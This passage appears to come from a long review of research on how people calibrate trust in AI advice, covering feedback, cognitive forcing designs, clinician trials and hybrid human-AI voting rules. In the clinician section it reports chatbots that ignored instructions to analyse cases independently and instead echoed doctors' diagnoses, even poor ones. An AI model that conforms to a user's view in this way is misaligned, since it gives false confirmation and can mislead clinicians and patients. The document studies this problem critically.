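In a further test, the researchers varied the number of confident errors from one to nine. A single error had no significant effect on bets, while three or more lowered them. Bets were slow to recover, and after round 40 participants who had seen five errors still bet only 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 cents for those who had seen none. By then they judged the system almost as accurately (90% against 92%). Bets are an imperfect measure of trust, because someone could bet 10 cents that the system was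 wrong. Still, these participants had become too cautious about a confidence display that was reliable again.

### Learning with and without feedback

The betting game revealed the right answer after every round, but people often ask an assistant about things they can't easily check. Some decisions never produce clear feedback. A user who rents the place on Mill Road will learn that it is too expensive, but won't learn what living on Park Street would have been like.

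*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing learning with and without feedback. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers afterwards.

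The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The model was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how often it persuaded participants in that conversation.

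| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser had been always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (123 students) | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students), conversation | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (online participants), GPT-5 | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

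Without feedback, four consecutive wrong answers did not reduce reliance. Participants in Experiment 3 didn't distinguish between the two advisers. The 48% and 38% are not significantly different, so they don't show a preference for the worse one. Experiment 3 is the strongest test of feedback because it assigned feedback at random, whereas Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times.

In the first two experiments, participants had only about 20% confidence on average in their answer to the last question, so many might have changed it anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is initial confidence from 0 to 1, which gives about 40% for these experiments. In Experiment 3, the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the estimate falls to about 3%. Even so, nearly half of the participants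 who received no feedback gave up the right answer on the advice of an adviser that was always wrong.

Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only the adviser's answer. The answer alone was much less persuasive than a conversation (17% against 42% overall), but feedback and past accuracy affected its persuasiveness in a similar way. People can therefore learn from feedback how much to trust an adviser's answers without talking to it.

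### A good record can make an error more convincing

Feedback helped participants judge the adviser, but not whether a particular answer was true. In the last conversation of Experiment 1, the adviser persuaded participants 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, not a significant difference. An adviser with a perfect record persuaded participants 96% of the time when its answer was false. In Experiment 3, feedback showing a perfect record raised the adviser's success rate in arguing for a wrong answer from 38% to 67%.

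In Lee and See's terms, the participants' trust had poor specificity. Similarly, feedback on ten correct answers about a lease could make a premature recommendation of Mill Road more convincing.

Shaw and Nave did find that participants distinguished better between individual answers when given feedback and rewards. Their puzzles may explain the difference, because a motivated person can solve them without outside information, whereas Experiment 1 used the questions participants felt least sure about. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that true claims had almost no advantage over false ones when participants were 50% confident in their own answer, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points when they were 90% confident. People seem to need some knowledge of their own before they can recognise a bad argument.

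Recognising a false claim doesn't necessarily make people rely less on the adviser, however. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, which covered questions participants felt sure about, an always-wrong adviser changed their minds in 53% of disagreements, compared with 83% for an always-right one. Participants without feedback had therefore resisted many of the false claims, and they rated the always-wrong adviser as wrong more often than the always-right one. But in the last conversation, both advisers were about equally persuasive.

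Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and falls when people see errors. GPT-5 won 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with the participant, while human advisers won 50%. After a good record, GPT-5 won 90%, which was not a significant increase. But GPT-5 argued for the truth more often in those first conversations than in the last. In a fairer comparison, its success rose from 74% to 90%, so a good record may also build some trust.

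The persuasion rates are unlikely to carry over to ordinary use, because assistants don't usually have instructions to defend a wrong answer and participants had no money at stake. The contrast between feedback and no feedback is more informative, since all the advisers in Experiment 3 had the same kind of instructions. But five short conversations in one sitting can't show what people learn over months.

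### Why feedback may leave beliefs unchanged

Feedback doesn't always change how reliable people say an AI is. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people did 30 tasks each, in grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each task, participants saw an AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then stated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future. After 67.3% of the 7,200 tasks, this number didn't change.

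Some of this is reasonable. The researchers compared the reports with a standard rule for learning from evidence. If a person starts with belief p₀, and that belief carries as much weight as S past observations, then after c right answers and f wrong ones it should be

(S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f).

Someone who starts at 80% with S = 10 should move to 9/11, or about 82%, after one right answer, and to 8/11, or about 73%, after one wrong answer. Leaving the slider at 80 after a right answer is therefore almost correct, and someone who thinks in round numbers may never report such a small change. Consistent with this, people were more likely to change their number the more the feedback differed from what they had expected.

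Small steps are only part of the explanation. Some participants never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy within any of the three sets of tasks, even though their feedback was as surprising on average as everyone else's. Their estimates were about 30 percentage points off at the start and equally far off at the end. The other participants started about as far off but ended 21 points off.

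When people did change their reports, they changed them by almost as much as they should under the rule. Biswas and colleagues therefore suggest that designers treat feedback that fails to change a belief as a separate problem from feedback that changes it too little. A running summary of the AI's record might help with the first problem, but they did not test one.

They also describe a third possibility, in which a user's stated belief changes but their reliance doesn't. Their analysis doesn't test this either. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closer to testing it. After feedback on four wrong answers, 61% of participants still adopted the adviser's answer in a fifth conversation. Participants then rated their willingness to follow the adviser in real life at only 2.5 out of 7 on average.

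## Making users wait, ask or decide first

Feedback can teach people how far to trust an assistant, but many users never get any. Designers can instead delay each answer, show it only on request, or have the user decide before seeing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested all three designs in one experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), and most later work starts from theirs. They borrowed the idea, called cognitive forcing, from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs make doctors think again before they settle on a diagnosis.

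### The meal experiment

The 199 participants, recruited online in the United States, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They made both choices from lists of about ten items, so someone guessing at random would pick the main source of carbohydrates about 10% of the time.

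A simulated AI identified that source correctly in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked the ingredient and suggested replacing something that was already low in carbohydrates. The experiment compared six versions of the task:

- no AI
- the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation (the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour)
- the same, plus the AI's stated confidence when it was unsure
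- the suggestion and explanation after a 30-second wait, during which a message said that the AI was processing the image
- the suggestion and explanation only if the participant clicked a button
- the participant's own decision first, then the suggestion and explanation, with a chance to change the decision

The last three are the forcing designs. The table pools them, and also pools the two versions that gave advice at once.

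| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the main source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the main source, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of source | – | 64% | 48% |
| Source and replacement both right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Source and replacement both right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong about the source, making users wait, ask or decide first cut overreliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of correct choices, to 27%. But people with no AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same meals, so these measures removed only part of the harm.

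Across all meals, forcing did not significantly change scores compared with immediate advice. The averages suggest that forcing lowered scores by roughly 5 percentage points when the AI was right (from about 72% to 67%), because the 19-point gain on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong should have raised the overall score by almost 5 points, but it rose by only 1. The estimated drop is rough because the averages come from separate statistical models.

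If it is about right, the gap between how often people followed right and wrong suggestions grew from 8 points to 19. Forcing would then have made people better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but also less willing to accept suggestions in general. With an AI that was right three times out of four, these two effects on accuracy would have nearly cancelled out.

### Whether the wait itself helped

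The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, and Buçinca and colleagues give no separate results for the wait. The analysis of wrong suggestions covers 663 decisions across five designs. With three wrong suggestions per person in each design, that is about 44 people per design, enough to detect only large differences. So the three may not have worked equally well, and most of the benefit could have come from one of them.

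The designs probably differ in their effects. If anchoring is the problem, having users decide first should help more than making them wait. Giving advice only on request lets users do without the AI's answer altogether.

The wait drew on an earlier study by Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*. In online and in-person experiments with simple visual recognition tasks, they varied how quickly an algorithm responded. When the algorithm was slower, people followed it more if it was good and somewhat less if it was bad. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

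This result is more encouraging than a general fall in reliance, because reliance moved in the right direction for both kinds of algorithm. However, telling a good algorithm from a bad one involves what Lee and See call resolution, while someone with a generally good assistant has the different problem of noticing the occasional bad answer. A wait may also change how competent the system seems, whatever the user does with the time. According to *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020), people see prediction as easy for algorithms and so don't take a slow response as a sign of quality. This also complicates the use of delays in chatbots.

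### People who enjoy thinking and people who don't

Buçinca and colleagues also used a four-item questionnaire to measure participants' need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They split participants at the median score. The figures below are for meals where the AI was wrong.

| | High need for cognition: advice at once → forcing | Low need for cognition: advice at once → forcing |
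| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the wrong choice of source | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% (not significant) |
| Found the main source | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Source and replacement both right | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% (not significant) |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that making users wait, ask or decide first mostly helped people who already like to think, and warn that it could widen the gap between them and people who like it less. The evidence for this is thin. The two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the main source (21 and 17 points), and a significant result in one group but not in the other doesn't show that the effects differ. The people who like to think also overrelied more to begin with, so they had more room to improve.

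People with a high need for cognition gained the most from forcing, but they trusted the AI less under it (3.56 out of 5, compared with 3.89) and were less keen to use the system often. Ratings from people with a low need for cognition hardly changed.

A later experiment suggests that advice on request in particular works differently for the two groups. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two exercise plans for fictional clients. When they had to ask for advice, those with a high need for cognition were more than twice as likely as the others to do so, and many of the others probably chose without any advice.

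### A break-even rule

Whether holding back advice pays depends on how often the AI is right. Take a question with two possible answers, such as Mill Road or Park Street. Let p be the AI's accuracy, R the share of its right answers that users end up agreeing with, and W the share of its wrong answers that they end up agreeing with, whether or not they saw the advice. With only two options, anyone who disagrees with a wrong answer is right, so users' accuracy is

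pR + (1 − p)(1 − W).

If a design lowers R by r and W by w, accuracy changes by

(1 − p)w − pr,

which is positive only when

w > r × p/(1 − p).

For cognitive forcing to improve accuracy when an AI is right 75% of the time, it has to reduce agreement with wrong answers by more than three times as much as agreement with right ones. The ratio rises to about 12 when the AI is right 92.5% of the time, and to 99 at 99%. For example, if a design makes users reject an extra 2% of right answers, it must also make them reject more than an extra 6% of wrong ones at 75% accuracy, or about 25% at 92.5%. Cognitive forcing therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as assistants improve.

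With more than two options, the required ratio can be higher still, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may pick another wrong one. The ratio is lower when overreliance does more harm than underreliance. If accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the required ratio is divided by k.

### When the AI is right 92.5% of the time

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing with a much more accurate AI. In three preregistered experiments, participants in Germany decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same man or two different men. Real face-recognition software supplied the advice, which was wrong for three pairs in every 40. Participants knew that the software could make mistakes but not how often, and they didn't learn whether their own decisions were right.

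In the first experiment (80 people), participants saw the advice at once for half of the pairs and only on request for the other half. They asked for it on 26.5% of the pairs where they had the choice. Results differed with the quality of the advice:

- When the AI was right, participants were slightly but significantly less accurate with advice on request.
- When it was wrong, they were somewhat more accurate, but not significantly.
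- Over all pairs, accuracy did not differ significantly.

The break-even rule predicts this pattern for an accurate AI. Any benefit applied to only three of the 40 pairs, so a small loss on the other 37 was enough to offset it.

Participants followed advice more often when they asked for it than when it appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues think that people asked when they were undecided and were then ready to accept the advice. But participants chose when to ask, so they probably asked about harder pairs, and the comparison doesn't show that asking makes people more compliant.

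In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict on whether two faces matched. Letting them request a score for how similar the faces were, instead of showing it at once, had no significant effect on accuracy, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Participants requested the score for 12.0% of pairs where the verdict was right and 19.9% where it was wrong, so they may have had some sense of which verdicts to doubt. After seeing the score, they were less likely to agree with the AI, which led to more mistakes when its verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was higher, but not significantly.

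### Advice only when the user disagrees

In the third experiment, 86 people worked without AI on some pairs, saw the AI's advice immediately on others, and decided first on the rest. When they decided first, they saw the advice only if it contradicted their answer, which they could then change. The table shows errors as a share of all decisions.

| | Advice at once | Decide first, advice on disagreement |
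| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected right advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 1.92% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Deciding first reduced both overreliance and underreliance when measured only on the advice people saw. But people got no help correcting a mistake when the AI had made the same one. Including those cases, the share of decisions that agreed with a wrong AI verdict rose from 2.12% to 2.82%. Compared with immediate advice, deciding first made participants significantly more accurate when the AI was right and significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

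These figures test the break-even rule in reverse, because this design increased agreement with the AI. Participants agreed with 38% of its wrong verdicts, up from 28%, and with 95.7% of its right ones, up from 94.0%. The first increase is about 5.5 times the second. Since this is below the break-even ratio of 12, overall accuracy should have risen. It did, from 92.3% to 93.2%, though the difference was not statistically significant. The AI alone scored 92.5%.

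The immediate wrong advice also did little harm in this experiment. Participants agreed with the AI's wrong verdict 28% of the time when they saw it at once, and made the same mistake on their own for 26% of the pairs it got wrong when they decided first. Most of the apparent overreliance here may therefore be error that people would have made anyway. In the meal experiment, by contrast, wrong advice cut correct choices of the source from 49% to 8%, so there was far more overreliance for forcing to remove.

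The number of options may be another reason for the difference. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a theoretical paper, suggests that deciding first helps because people can think of alternatives before the AI's answer dominates their thinking. People choosing among ten ingredients can overlook some of them, so deciding first may help them more than it helps people judging whether two faces match, who have only two answers to consider.

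Deciding first did not make participants cling to their answers. They switched 59% of the time when the AI correctly contradicted them and 16% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them. They distinguished right advice from wrong well, though they felt less sure when they accepted right advice than when they rejected wrong advice. The task, in which a guess took seconds and mattered little to participants, gives little support to the fear that people "freeze" on their first guess, as the theory of need for closure would allow.

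Disagreement with the AI is also a good time to make people think. The AI was right about 92.5% of all pairs, but in only 64% of the cases where a participant's first answer contradicted it. If a design adds a pause or a warning only in those cases, the break-even ratio falls from 12 to about 1.8 (0.64/0.36).

Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed advice may suit high-risk settings such as passport control, where scepticism is preferable to automatic acceptance. High risk alone doesn't justify the delay, because an impostor gets through if an officer either accepts a wrong "match" or rejects a correct "mismatch". More scepticism towards "match" verdicts would make the border safer, but extending it to every verdict might not.

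### Pausing when trust is high

If forcing reduces accuracy when people are already careful, an assistant could reserve it for when they are not. In *Adjust for Trust* (2026, first posted in 2025), Srinivasan and Thomason tried this by varying the assistant's behaviour according to the user's current trust.

Participants worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered on their own, saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Members of the public answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. The AI was right about 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence.

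Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they accepted its diagnoses. When the AI contradicted them, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then tested two 10-second pauses on the science questions. When trust was below 5, participants saw a message that the AI was thinking before its answer appeared. This pause didn't noticeably reduce inappropriate reliance or improve accuracy. When trust was above 8, the AI's answer appeared immediately, but participants were asked to consider it carefully and had to wait before giving a final answer. This pause reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

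The second result is some of the best evidence that a pause can help, because the pause added a benefit beyond two other forms of friction. Everyone in the experiment had already made a first decision, and they had to wait at least 10 seconds before entering it.

Only the pause after the answer worked, but its timing may not be the reason, because the two pauses also came at different levels of trust and with different messages. The successful pause included a request to think carefully, which may have mattered more than the 10 seconds. No group had a pause on every question, so it isn't clear that matching the pause to trust made any difference. Each group had only about 30 people.

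There is better evidence for adapting explanations to users' trust. Participants saw a short argument for why the AI's answer might be wrong when their trust was high, and one for why it was right when their trust was low. Showing the counter-arguments on every question generally helped less than showing them only at high trust. With the overconfident AI, showing them every time left participants worse off at high-trust moments than showing none, perhaps because participants had stopped reading them closely.

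The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. Overreliance fell from 56% to 42% when trust was high, and underreliance fell from 65% to 44% when trust was low. Accuracy at these moments rose from 58% to 68%.

This would be hard to copy in an ordinary assistant, which has no direct measure of how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction, such as using the AI's recent accuracy. The best estimate had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the trust users reported, and none was good at identifying moments of very high or very low trust. Asking users to rate their trust hardly changed their behaviour in the experiment, but doing so after every answer would be tiresome.

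High trust isn't necessarily too much trust. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that an assistant should ideally respond to miscalibrated trust, which would also require information about its own accuracy.

The exercise study mentioned above shows what perfect knowledge of that kind could achieve. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues used data from 142 people to learn which form of help led to the most correct choices in each situation. The resulting policy tended to give a recommendation and explanation when the AI was right and no help when it was wrong. People helped this way did better than people who always got advice. Those with a high need for cognition reached 75% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for the AI alone.

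However, the policy had access to whether the AI's answer was correct, which the researchers call unrealistic. With that information, an assistant that had wrongly recommended Mill Road could recommend Park Street instead. A real assistant would have to estimate its own uncertainty, and each confident mistake would reduce the benefit.

### Does forcing help by construction?

One objection to this research is that it tests something obvious. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, writes in a blog post that she is disappointed when the solution to an important problem turns out to be interrupting people. If a moment's thought prevents a bad decision, she argues, people weren't deciding deliberately in the first place. The result is then of little use for understanding the harder cases, in which people think carefully but start from mistaken beliefs.

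Showing people advice only when they request it tends to reduce their agreement with wrong answers even if they think no harder, because they can't be misled by advice they never see. In the face-matching experiment, participants left almost three-quarters of the available advice unseen.

Making users wait, ask or decide first guarantees less exposure to advice, or more time with it, but not better decisions. In the meal and face-matching experiments, overall accuracy did not improve significantly, and the message that the AI was thinking had no clear effect. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) found the same in a writing task, in which people read a conversation and a reference document and then wrote the next reply. Those who first wrote their own version used less of the AI's text, but the AI's made-up statements still lowered the quality of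 their replies. Writing a reply is harder than choosing an ingredient, so people may have had less effort to spare for checking.

These designs do not automatically make users better at distinguishing correct AI answers from wrong ones. The participants who switched their answers after 59% of the AI's correct contradictions and 16% of its wrong ones were distinguishing between the two, not just being more suspicious of the AI.

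The reason forcing sometimes works is less clear. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that it may have reduced overreliance in the meal experiment by making the task harder, which would change how much effort it takes to accept an answer relative to engaging with it. Participants' ratings offer little support for this, since they rated the task about equally difficult with forcing (2.84 out of 5) and when the advice appeared immediately (2.86), although they rated the forcing designs as more complex.

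Hullman thinks forcing is useful as a baseline, even if its success is unsurprising, because it shows how much attention alone achieves. A new kind of explanation that cut overreliance from 64% to 50% would look impressive next to an ordinary explanation, but less so if a plain instruction to stop and think cut it to 48%. Without this comparison, researchers may credit the content of an elaborate explanation with an effect that comes from interrupting the user.

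A reply to her post says that interrupting people is harder than it sounds, because they rarely interrupt themselves. The commenter once drove 45 minutes to work and realised on arrival that they had paid no attention to the road. Unlike participants in an experiment, users of a product can switch off an interruption or go elsewhere. In the meal experiment, people tended to handle wrong advice best when using the systems they trusted and liked least, so users may abandon the most protective designs first.

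## AI advice before or after a clinician's own diagnosis

Deciding first protects people's judgment from the AI's influence. But users often type their own view into a chatbot conversation, and this can influence the chatbot's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues found signs of this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026, first posted in 2025), which compared doctors who saw a chatbot's diagnosis before forming their own with doctors who saw it afterwards.

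### The trial

The 70 participants were US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. Thirty-nine were residents, who are still training in their specialty, and 31 were attendings, who have finished. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so the AI is unlikely to have seen them in training. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner.

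The researchers randomly assigned sessions of up to five doctors to one of two arms:

- **AI as first opinion (27 doctors, 108 cases).** Doctors pasted the case into the chatbot, read its five possible diagnoses and seven next steps, and then wrote their own answers.
- **AI as second opinion (43 doctors, 146 cases).** Doctors first answered using conventional resources such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot, which gave its own analysis and a critical comparison of the two. Finally, they kept or changed their answers.

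No separate group worked without AI. The score for conventional resources comes from the second-opinion arm's answers before they consulted the chatbot.

Graders scored each answer out of 19 without knowing where it came from. Three plausible diagnoses, with evidence for and against each, earned up to 15 points. The final diagnosis and the next steps earned up to 2 points each.

| | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
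| Conventional resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors in both arms scored significantly higher with AI than doctors did with conventional resources. The difference between the arms was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of deciding first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

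Doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. These parts carry only 4 of the 19 marks, so the difference adds less than 2 points to the total score. The evidence is also weaker than for the main result, because this was a secondary outcome and the researchers used a simple test that did not account for each doctor contributing several cases, which can make a chance difference look significant.

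If doctors who saw the AI's advice first did do better, the AI's accuracy may explain it. Everett and colleagues suggest that AI advice is more persuasive when it comes before the doctor's own assessment. When the AI scores 87% and doctors score 75%, following its advice more often raises the doctors' average score. The trial doesn't report how often doctors accepted wrong suggestions, so it can't show whether either order helped them tell good advice from bad.

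An earlier trial by some of the same researchers used the same cases with ordinary GPT-4 and found no significant benefit to doctors. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to their collaborative design. But 32% of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new trial, so experience may explain part of the improvement.

### What a second opinion changed

In the second-opinion arm, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Over half of the increases were at least two points out of a possible four, while all but one of the decreases were a single point. The number of perfect scores rose from 61 to 88.

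Very low total scores were also rarer in both AI groups than in the group using conventional resources. Everett and colleagues conclude that the AI mainly helped doctors avoid their worst performances, but they base this on the spread of scores and report no separate test of this claim.

Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case twice, but the trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, which would have shown how much. Nearly all participants said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses, but the trial didn't compare confidence with accuracy.

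Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found a similar balance of benefit and harm in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six doctors answered dermatology questions, saw a language model's answer with cited sources, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors changed 110 of 736 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

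This study also recorded whether the AI was right. Doctors who had been wrong adopted its right answer 64% of the time, and doctors who had been right resisted its wrong answer 65% of the time. Both figures depended heavily on whether they thought a cited source supported the AI:

| | Saw a supporting source | Saw none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopted the AI's right answer | 77% | 34% |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 35% | 92% |

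Deciding first therefore did little to protect doctors from a wrong answer that seemed well sourced. The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't vary the sources at random, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference.

### When the AI anchors on the clinician

In the second-opinion arm of the trial, the chatbot received the case and the doctor's answers together, with instructions to complete an independent analysis before considering the answers. While reading the transcripts, the researchers began to suspect that it hadn't followed those instructions.

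The researchers checked 29 encounters from each arm, all on the same two cases. When the chatbot had received the doctor's answers, its supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it hadn't, its analysis contained all three diagnoses from a doctor in the other arm 3% of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The check was small and had not been planned.

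Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) followed up on the trial in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, running GPT-4o on the same cases many times, with and without the doctors' notes. GPT-4o's list shared at least three diagnoses with the doctor's in 8.3% of runs without the notes and 79.4% of runs with them, even though it was instructed not to mimic the doctor.

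Lopez and colleagues also tested the effect of bad notes, since copying a good doctor does no obvious harm. They used 61 published cases and eight models from 2024 and 2025, some with several levels of reasoning. On average, the models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when the notes included it, and 5.4 points less often when the notes left it out and proposed poor next steps. With the bad notes, GPT-4o dropped by 29.8 points and GPT-5 without reasoning by 10.4. GPT-5 with reasoning dropped by less than 5 points, and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

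Agreement between a doctor and an AI is stronger evidence that they are right when the AI's judgment is independent of the doctor's. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time about whether a mole needs a biopsy, an AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They agree on the right answer in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of cases and on the wrong one in 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75%. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time.

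Now suppose the AI sees the doctor's answer and repeats it half the time. The two agree more often, but when they do, their shared answer is right only 83% of the time. The AI also contradicts a mistaken doctor half as often, in about 11% of all cases instead of 21%. A doctor who took the AI's agreement as independent confirmation would be too confident.

A doctor can decide first and still get an independent opinion from the AI by writing down an answer and giving the chatbot only the case. Some participants in the trial did this by mistake when they forgot to paste in their answers. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues likewise recommend getting the AI's analysis before entering one's own reasoning. Admitting uncertainty also helps. When the notes began with a statement that the doctor was not confident, the three models tested regained the accuracy they had lost because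 of bad notes.

### Combining separate judgments

If the human and the AI judge separately, they need a way to settle disagreements. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a rule called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; if not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

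They tested the rule on ten existing datasets with about 41,800 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks were:

- diagnosing skin cancer (two datasets)
- classifying growths seen in colonoscopies (two datasets)
- judging whether beer and book reviews were positive (two datasets)
- spotting fake hotel reviews
- spotting deepfake videos
- judging whether news headlines were true
- predicting whether offenders would be rearrested

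Most of the AIs were specialised classifiers, not chatbots. The researchers paired people who had answered without AI, applied the rule, and compared its accuracy with that of people who had seen the AI's advice. The rule was more accurate in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall, though the difference was negligible for beer reviews.

The advantage comes from how the two methods resolve disagreements between the first person and the AI. The table shows how often the final answer was right in those cases.

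| | Person sees the AI's advice | Second person breaks the tie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly stuck to their own view, which helped when the AI was wrong but hurt more often than it helped. *The Devil's Advocate*, a study of doctors who diagnose swallowing disorders, offers one possible reason. It argues that advice given after a decision makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten experts' professional identity.

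Tie-breakers weren't much better than people who saw the advice at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. They sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, a gap of 18 points, compared with 14 points (34% and 20%) for people who saw the advice. The main difference is that tie-breakers sided with the AI more often, which made them more accurate because it was usually right. Following the AI in every disagreement would have been about as accurate on average, since the AI and the tie-breakers were each right in 21 of the 34 disagreements per 100 cases.

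### A worked case

The mole example shows how the rule works. Let h be a doctor's accuracy and a the AI's. If all errors are unrelated, the rule's accuracy is

ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah.

The first term covers cases where the first doctor and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and the tie-breaker sides with the first doctor. In the third, the first doctor is wrong and the tie-breaker sides with the AI. With h = 0.75 and a = 0.85, this gives

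0.638 + 0.084 + 0.159 = 0.881.

The rule is right 88% of the time, which is better than either the doctor or the AI alone, and it needs a second doctor in 32.5% of cases. If the first doctor saw the AI's advice instead, and responded as people did in the ten datasets, accuracy would be

0.638 + 0.75 × 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.85 × 0.34 = 0.80.

The 88% is optimistic because cases that mislead the AI tend to mislead people too. With the tie-breakers' actual success rates of 71% and 47%, accuracy is 84%, slightly below the AI alone. Accuracy also drops if the AI sees the first doctor's answer. If it repeats that answer half the time, as in the earlier example, accuracy falls from 88% to 82%. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a companion paper, concludes more generally that the rule can't beat both the AI and a majority vote of three people when human and AI judgments are highly correlated.

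The comparison with advice also isn't quite fair, because the rule uses more people. It needed a tie-breaker in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and Berger and colleagues didn't test how well two people would do if both saw the AI's advice. The rule also needs people who are good at the task. On the hotel reviews, people without AI were right only 51% of the time, and some forms of advice that included the AI's answer beat the rule. Finally, this was a reanalysis, and real tie-breakers might answer differently because they would know that someone had disagreed with the AI.

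### Where a vote can't replace a conversation

The rule works for questions with two possible answers, but the doctors in the trial had to list diagnoses, weigh evidence and propose next steps, and a tie-breaker might well have produced a third list. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used a more elaborate method that weighted human and AI diagnoses differently, but the companion paper notes that such methods need substantial training data.

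A vote can't supply missing information either. If the AI and a friend both recommend Mill Road without knowing the user's budget, the rule still selects Mill Road. Their errors aren't independent because both come from the same missing detail, which only the user can provide if asked. When a choice depends on what the user values, a second person may also break the tie according to different priorities.

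Conversation lets people correct specific mistakes. One doctor in the trial noticed that the chatbot had mentioned a fever that wasn't in the case, and the chatbot withdrew the claim. Under the tie-breaking rule, nobody would have examined the AI's reasons.

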